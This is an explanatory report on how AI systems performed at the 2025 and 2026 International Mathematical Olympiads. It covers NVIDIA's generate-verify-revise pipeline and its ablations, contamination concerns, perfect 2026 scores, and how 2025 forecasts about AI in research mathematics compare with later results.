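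NVIDIA trained the second specialist with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra could solve in one, two or three of four attempts, because a model can't learn from comparing attempts that all succeed or all fail. The reward was like DeepSeek's but without the part for honest self-assessment, so that part can't be essential.

During the contest, the original model and the two specialists each wrote 128 proofs of every problem, using eight prompts that suggested different approaches, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples. Each specialist then checked every proof eight times, and the program accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. Otherwise the three models revised the best 16 proofs, producing 192 new ones per round, for up to eight rounds including the first. A final stage gave each finalist 48 more judgements. One problem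 could take at most 29,520 calls, about an eighteenth of DeepSeek's maximum.

IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It lost marks only on Problems 3 and 6, scoring one point on each. It had found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes and did not improve on them in the rest of each session. NVIDIA then left it running on Problem 6. After nearly eight and a half hours, it produced a better solution, which independent mathematicians unofficially scored 4 out of 7. Gaining those three points took another 890 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour).

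### What each ingredient added

Moshkov and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 30 problems, 20 of them previously unpublished. A jury of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum of 210 points. The table's first two score columns count only proofs that the system's own verifier accepted. The last column also counts the best available proof for each remaining problem.

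| Models used | Accepted after round 1 | Accepted after round 8 | All problems after round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned specialist | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

Fine-tuning doubled the first-round score, but by the final round the original model scored only three points lower. Reinforcement learning added 18 points to the final score.

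The rise from 34 to 145 exaggerates the benefit of revising proofs, because a good first-round proof scores nothing until the verifier accepts it. A fairer comparison counts the best proof of every problem at both stages. The reinforcement-learning specialist's best first-round proofs earned 135 points, and it finished with 180. Revision therefore added about 45 points, more than twice as much as the training. This is a rough estimate, since the two runs used different prompts and numbers of checks. Even the first-round score came from 128 attempts per problem, and NVIDIA didn't test the model with only one attempt per problem.

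**Parallel sampling.** Doubling the specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 doubled the computation but raised its score only from 135 to 139. Combining 128 attempts from this specialist with 64 from the fine-tuned one used about the same total computation and scored 159. With 128 attempts each, the two specialists together produced accepted proofs for 18 problems, but only six of those had accepted proofs from both.

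A model's parallel attempts may be too similar for extra ones to help. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,156 pairs of parallel lines of reasoning from a small model trained by reinforcement learning. Another model rated 62% of the pairs at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. Training had rewarded correct answers, which the small model could get most easily by repeating its most reliable method in different words. The study used short-answer problems and a model's similarity ratings, so it offers only a possible explanation for NVIDIA's result.

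NVIDIA also tried combining attempts, which is close to what Google said its IMO system did. In one test, the model wrote each new proof from the useful parts of four different proofs. This solved 22 of 47 problems, the same number as revising one proof at a time. In another test, every revision could draw on lessons from all earlier attempts. This version progressed faster at first, but after ten rounds it had solved 42 of 51 problems, against 44 for the ordinary method. Google's method may have worked better, but its value isn't obvious.

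**Verification.** To compare rules for accepting a proof, NVIDIA took 300 proofs, mostly hard to judge, and treated the jury's marks as the truth.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned specialist, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

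The search can work even though the verifier rejects four in five correct proofs, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end. If the verifier accepts a wrong proof, the search stops and that problem is probably lost. The strict rule depended on training, because the original model passed nearly a third of the wrong proofs even when all eight of its checks had to agree.

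More checks can't remove errors that the models share. One proof passed all 24 checks by NVIDIA's three models, but the jury gave it 0. It contained the false claim that swapping the columns of a grid wouldn't affect the answer, much like SU-01's failed solution to Problem 6 in 2025.

NVIDIA tested a shortcut that cut the checks per proof from 64 to three and revised only the top 32 proofs. The shortcut discarded the draft that had led to the accepted proof in 44% of the problems that the full system had solved by revision.

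Language models graded most of these experiments, and their scores can be too high. On the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's verifier and the jury both estimated about 32 points because they gave Problems 3 and 6 more credit than the official graders did. An error of two points out of 42 would not erase the larger differences, such as the 45 points gained from refinement, but the three points gained from fine-tuning could easily be noise.

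### Had the models seen the solutions?

Solutions to the 2025 IMO had been public for months when these models came out, so recall could have inflated their scores. DeepSeek took its training problems from an olympiad discussion site, and its description of the data includes no step for removing that exam. The SU-01 team filtered out problems that overlapped with its tests, but its examples came from a DeepSeek model that may have seen the test problems. NVIDIA used the 2025 IMO to track the training of its reinforcement-learning specialist, and Moshkov and colleagues sensibly report no separate score for that model on that exam.

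The results on Problem 6 are good evidence against simple memorisation. DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and SU-01 all solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, although its solution was just as public. A model reciting solutions would probably have solved the sixth too. However, a long proof may be harder to recall than a short one, and exposure could still have helped in smaller ways, for example by making the right approach to Problem 1 more likely.

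Scores on new exams are better evidence. SU-01 also scored 35 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, ten points above the gold line. NVIDIA's 30 points in 2026 are the strongest evidence, because the problems were new and official graders marked the proofs. That score supports the method, but it doesn't establish what the same system would have scored on the 2025 problems without having seen them.

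Google's solution to Problem 6 is less open to doubt than the other late results on the 2025 exam because, according to Feng and colleagues, the model's training data ended before that IMO. However, they don't claim that the problem was strictly unseen.

### What this implies about the systems of July 2025

A published method can produce the 2025 score. It trains a model to judge proofs as well as write them, then has the model write, check and revise many proofs of each problem. Reaching the score therefore doesn't require a secret breakthrough beyond this method. The method is also consistent with several of the companies' statements, including Hsu's remark about grading outputs without single answers and Google's thanks to colleagues for an "enhanced inference approach".

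That doesn't show that either company used it. Huang and Yang's program solved the same five problems without new training, and ByteDance and Harmonic solved them with formal proofs, so you can't infer the method from the score. Shao and colleagues cite Google's result to show that language models can verify complex proofs, but they inferred this from the outcome, without inside knowledge of the system.

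SU-01 is small, but it learned from the output of a much larger DeepSeek model and used DeepSeekMath-V2 as its judge. Neither model existed in July 2025, so SU-01's result doesn't show that a small model could have done the same then. Google and OpenAI had to reach the score without such teacher models.

According to the recipe, NVIDIA's whole run at the 2026 IMO used 2.3 billion tokens and about 4,785 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 530 GPUs running throughout both four-and-a-half-hour sessions. The system produced the proof it submitted for Problem 1 after 5.6 million tokens, or about 12 GPU-hours. OpenAI's "very expensive" run could have used a similar amount of compute or many times more.

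## How readings of the 2025 results compare with what AI did next

Within days of the July 2025 announcements, mathematicians and commentators were arguing about what the two scores of 35 meant for the future of AI in mathematics, and a few gave dates for their predictions. We can now check their conclusions against the 2026 olympiad and a run of results in research mathematics.

### What people concluded in summer 2025

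Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, made the most specific optimistic forecast. He told Reuters that mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems. He expected mathematicians and AI to collaborate once AI could solve hard reasoning problems in natural language.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a grander and vaguer claim, writing that the result "may end up looking like a moon-landing moment for AI". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis quoted this in Marcus's newsletter and called it preposterous, because the systems had tied for 27th place in a contest for high-school students.

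Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, took a middle position in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Litt found the result "obviously immensely impressive" but did not think it put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, clearly on the horizon. IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt suspected that obstacles such as difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, which keep AI from doing many other jobs, would also arise in research. He allowed that AI might overcome some or all of them soon, or might have done so already.

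Kevin Buzzard gave proving the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what AI was not close to doing. He doubted that skill at olympiad problems would lead directly to progress in research. Marcus and Davis supported him with evidence from human careers. Many top mathematicians did well in these contests when young, but many did not, and many high scorers became competent mathematicians but not outstanding ones. This is a fair point about people, but it is less clear what it implies for a machine, which can have a very different mix of strengths from any student.

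Marcus and Davis also made the firmest negative forecast. Before the IMO, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". By their count, AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture about the axioms of Boolean algebra, in 1996.

Epoch AI made no forecast, and argued that this exam had revealed little about new abilities. It did see a gain in reliability, which it thought might matter well beyond mathematics, because if a model can learn people's standards for judging a prose proof, it might also learn the standards of other fields where experts can recognize good work.

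Some of the companies' own staff were cautious. In its summary of an interview with OpenAI's IMO team, Sequoia Capital mentions a "humbling gap" between competition problems and real research breakthroughs, a point close to Litt's.

### Perfect scores in Shanghai

The next IMO took place in Shanghai from 10 to 20 July 2026, with 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). The gold cutoff was 29 points, and only seven students got full marks.

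Two Chinese companies, Huawei, which makes electronics, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), which runs a social network, reported that their systems had done so too. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP story published by GMA News, reported both results. NVIDIA's open system, described earlier, also entered and scored 30.

| System | Points | Who marked |
|---|---|---|
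| Huawei's contest agent | 42 | IMO |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO |
| NVIDIA's open system | 30 | IMO |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Reported by the investor Deedy Das |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model | 42 | Blind graders, for Cline |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model | 30 | Blind graders, for Cline |

The two perfect official scores came from quite different systems. 钟 (2026) reports in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei built an agent specially for contests. The agent turns a worded problem into a formal representation, reasons at length while reviewing its intermediate results, and calls outside tools for symbolic algebra and geometric drawing. RedNote entered a language model, dots-note-3.0. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that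 it was the lightest of the three models in its family and still in beta. RedNote said it would release the model openly.

Both companies said they were first. Huawei's claim was about agents and RedNote's was about language models, so both can be right.

A perfect score in 2026 means more than 35 did in 2025, because it leaves no wide gap between the hardest problem solved and the easiest one missed. But when half a dozen systems all score 42, we can't tell from the scores which is best, or how much harder the problems would have to be before one of them failed.

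Anyone could buy some of these models. When Google announced its ICPC result in September 2025, subscribers could use only "a lightweight version" of Deep Think, according to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025). Ten months later Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the IMO problems to four leading models himself and reported full marks for all of them. One of the four was AxiomProver, made by the start-up Axiom Math. It writes its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check all six.

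Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* is the most informative of the unofficial tests. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the six problems to find the cheapest possible gold, had the proofs graded blind and published the records of the runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points for 12 cents. Cline put that at roughly a 140th of the cost of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, so Fable 5's run must have cost about $17.

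A year earlier, in MathArena's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points at a cost of $108, using a tournament of 32 attempts. The exams and graders were different, but no plausible difference could explain a later score more than twice as high at 1/900 of the price.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's 12-cent gold is less certain than the headline suggests, because it cleared the cutoff by a single point. On the same exam, NVIDIA's verifier and its jury of language models both gave NVIDIA's proofs about 32 points, two more than the IMO did. If Cline's graders also scored two points too high, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have had 28 points and a silver. The broader finding, that a very cheap model can now solve about four olympiad problems, would hold with either score.

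These tests also rely on the tester to keep models away from solutions, which spread quickly after an exam. Training data is easier to rule out as a source of solutions. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, for example, includes the July 2026 IMO among its evaluations and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026.

The programming contest leaves less room for this kind of comparison because OpenAI solved all 12 problems in 2025, and later systems can't improve on a perfect score. Open models from NVIDIA and DeepSeek have since come close, solving ten of the same 12 problems, although the problems were already public by then.

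### Whether the rules answered the complaints

The arrangements in Shanghai addressed the biggest complaint of 2025, that OpenAI had chosen its own markers. According to AFP, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit within a set time, and the organisers graded their answers. RedNote said the rules "strictly prohibited" human intervention.

NVIDIA's result suggests why outside marking was useful. If the company had relied on its own verifier, it would have announced a score about two points too high. The difference did not affect its medal, but in 2025 a two-point error would have turned a silver into a gold.

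It is less certain who checked the conditions. In 2025 the informatics olympiad distinguished between systems that its staff supervised on site and systems that nobody supervised. For the 2026 IMO, the source for the ban on human help is RedNote, one of the companies it applied to. In Huawei's announcement, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulates the company because its solutions "have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". His wording, which is similar to what he used a year earlier, covers the six proofs but not the conditions under which they were produced.

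Terence Tao's objection to comparing machines with students also still applies. Huawei's agent, for example, could use algebra software that students may not bring into the exam. NVIDIA, at least, published the computation it used to score its 30 points.

The coordinators also objected to the timing of the 2025 announcements, and many of them wanted companies to wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. In 2026, Huawei's score was public on the evening of 21 July, the day after the olympiad ended, and RedNote's followed within a day. But Huawei's announcement included Dolinar's congratulations, so it seems unlikely that the IMO objected. The organisers may have decided that a quick announcement was tolerable if it was orderly and gave an official score.

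When AFP reported the first two official scores, neither Google nor OpenAI had announced one, and AFP thought other laboratories might follow. Before the 2025 contest, Buzzard worried about this kind of silence because it can hide a poor result. That suspicion isn't very strong here, at least for OpenAI, because a model it was already selling got full marks when outsiders tested it. The suspicion matters more for companies whose models nobody else can test. Huawei says it took part by special invitation, and without a list of everyone the IMO invited, we can't say what share of the entrants did well.

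### From olympiad problems to open ones

Litt and Buzzard treated research as a separate question because in research nobody can promise that a proof exists, that it is short, or even that the statement is true. An olympiad contestant knows that the problem has already been solved and that the solution fits on a page or two.

Evidence began to arrive well before the Shanghai olympiad. *AI and Math State of the Art*, a timeline of the year to June 2026, includes OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how fast the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow as the number of points on a flat surface increases. Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs, and four points forming two equilateral triangles of the same side length with a shared side give five.

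A square grid of n points gives about 2n pairs that are one unit apart. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, and conjectured that no arrangement gives many more. Under his conjecture, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires finding arrangements of more and more points that exceed the bound for one particular ε, and proving that they do.

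The problem AI solved has something in common with Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO. There, too, the natural arrangement was not the best one, and finding a better one took the kind of leap that Alexander Wei of OpenAI had called a weak point of AI models. But Problem 6 also required a proof that no arrangement could do better, which a disproof does not require.

Other results came from people and AI systems sharing the work. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (May 2026) reported that five leading journals had accepted articles containing proofs by AxiomProver. Researchers choose a problem and give it to the system in ordinary language. The system translates the problem into Lean and searches for a proof, which used to be the longest step. People then write the article, explaining the result.

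By October, the division of labour at Axiom Math was sometimes more complicated. Its engineers were formalising a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which concerns finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, when they found counterexamples to an assertion that the proof relied on. The proof failed, though the theorem still holds because other proofs exist. The resulting paper develops a different proof, drawing on work by Ronald Solomon from 1976, and AxiomProver formalised the version for simple groups. Researchers sometimes build on flawed papers, but no olympiad tests the ability to find such flaws, because contestants can trust every theorem they quote.

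Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes how OpenAI then used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, on problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI published ten solutions, with versions in Lean, and estimated that each cost under $2,000 at the prices of its existing GPT-5.6 Sol model.

A decade without progress can mean that a problem is very hard or that few people were working on it, so the ten problems probably vary in difficulty. More importantly, Willison asked on how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 without getting a solution. If the model solved one problem in ten, each solution really cost closer to $20,000, which would still be cheap. But a mathematician deciding whether to try the system on their own problem needs to know the success rate, which can't be worked out from ten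 successes alone. Joseph Myers had made the same complaint about Harmonic a year before.

People still shaped this sort of work in ways that are easy to overlook. A few days earlier, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography, using $100,000 in tokens. According to Willison, the prompts included "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Somebody had evidently judged the model's early ideas too easy and asked for harder ones.

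Litt and Buzzard had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as their example. It concerns the zeta function, an infinite sum that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. This would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be, and that the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a number x grows hardly faster than the square root of x. Mathematicians tried to prove the conjecture for more than a century and a half before a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026, 16 months after Litt's statement.

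### How the readings held up

Jung's prediction came true within the year he allowed, as journals accepted articles with machine-made proofs in them and OpenAI disproved a conjecture that mathematicians cared about. He was less accurate about how this would happen, since he expected collaboration to follow from reasoning in natural language, and AxiomProver's published proofs are in Lean. Jung was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, so his confidence may have rested on more than a score of 35. An outsider with only the public evidence could reasonably have been less sure.

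Litt's reading holds up better than his Riemann hypothesis example might suggest. He asked whether a proof was *clearly* on the horizon, and on the evidence of July 2025 it was not. He also said the obstacles might soon fall. Readers who remembered his "obviously not" but forgot this hedge would have been badly surprised, and his tone arguably encouraged them to read him that way.

The prices of AI runs roughly fit Litt's argument about timescales. A working year of 2,000 hours is more than a thousand times as long as the hour and a half a student has for an IMO problem. Claude Fable 5's run in Cline's test cost about $17 for six problems, or less than $3 each. OpenAI's limit of $2,000 per open problem is about 700 times that, and 700 times an hour and a half is roughly half a working year. The match is partly luck, since the models were different and $2,000 was a ceiling. Still, it suggests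 Litt was right that research takes vastly more work than an olympiad problem, though the extra work turned out to be affordable.

Buzzard had said only that success in research was far from certain to follow, so the later results don't refute him. We still can't say that olympiad skill caused those results. Better training and more computation could have improved both, with the improvement showing up first at the olympiad.

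Marcus and Davis are harder to judge because the forecast they dismissed was loose. Schmidt's year ran out no later than July 2026. By then AI had solved some open problems. But a world-class mathematician also decides which questions are worth asking and builds theories that other people use, and no results by then show a machine doing so. On a strict reading Schmidt was wrong about the date, but "pure fantasy" was still a bad description of a forecast that might have been early by months. Their survey of the past was also a poor guide, since one autonomous theorem in almost thirty years is weak evidence of the rate once the methods change. They were much more careful about research in general, writing that "only time will tell".

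Epoch AI's reading has aged well, oddly enough, given how much happened afterwards. It was a claim about what one exam could reveal. Suppose that in July 2025 you gave a 30% chance to AI solving notable open problems within a year. Suppose also that a score of 35 was 90% likely if that future was coming and 70% likely if it was not, because the systems were nearly at that level already. After the announcements your estimate should have risen to

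(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.36.

The numbers are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion. AI progress did turn out to be fast, but the score was still only weak evidence that it would be. If the exam had included a problem rated 40 and both systems had solved it, the two likelihoods would have differed more and the estimate should have changed more.

Later changes in expert opinion give this some support. *AI and Math State of the Art* records that Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields medalists, revised their expectations of AI during the year to June 2026. They had known about the gold-level scores since the start of that year, but changed their minds only after seeing results on open problems.

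The comparison to the moon landing looks less silly than it did, though it fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much better than it fits five solved olympiad problems.

### Which methods carried over

Google provides the clearest link between the 2025 systems and research, because it kept developing the same system. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think kept improving with more test-time compute beyond olympiad level, on a private set of PhD-level exercises called FutureMath Basic. These exercises have known answers, so they fall between contest problems and research. Google's research agent Aletheia, built around a separate verifier, reasoned better with less computation. Long reasoning and heavy computation therefore remained useful beyond the olympiads, but Google also gained a good deal by organising them differently.

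The link is weaker for OpenAI, whose 2025 team said its training methods were not specific to mathematics. A general model that solves ten research problems a year later is what one would expect if that was true, but also if OpenAI had since replaced those methods.

Litt's list of obstacles helps show what was new. DeepSeek's trained verifier, published four months after the 2025 IMO, was one way to work around the lack of clear rewards. Systems became more consistent when they checked each proof dozens of times and repaired it. Spending more money seems to have partly overcome the difficulty of long-term planning, since a company willing to spend $2,000 or $100,000 on a question can let a system fail many times before it succeeds.

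The other big change was the return of formal proof. In 2026, OpenAI published its ten results with Lean versions, and Axiom Math built its whole approach on Lean. Many people had concluded that prose proofs had displaced formal ones after Google, which had relied on Lean in 2024, dropped it from its 2025 IMO entry and OpenAI chose not to use formal verification.

Developers have more reason to produce formal proofs for research problems than for olympiad problems. At an olympiad, coordinators who know the problem well will read a two-page proof within days. A long proof of an open problem may have only a handful of competent readers in the world, and they are busy. People had to translate each problem into formal language before the 2024 systems could start, but AxiomProver does the translation itself. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the open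 problem and not an easier one that resembles it, because Lean can't check that.
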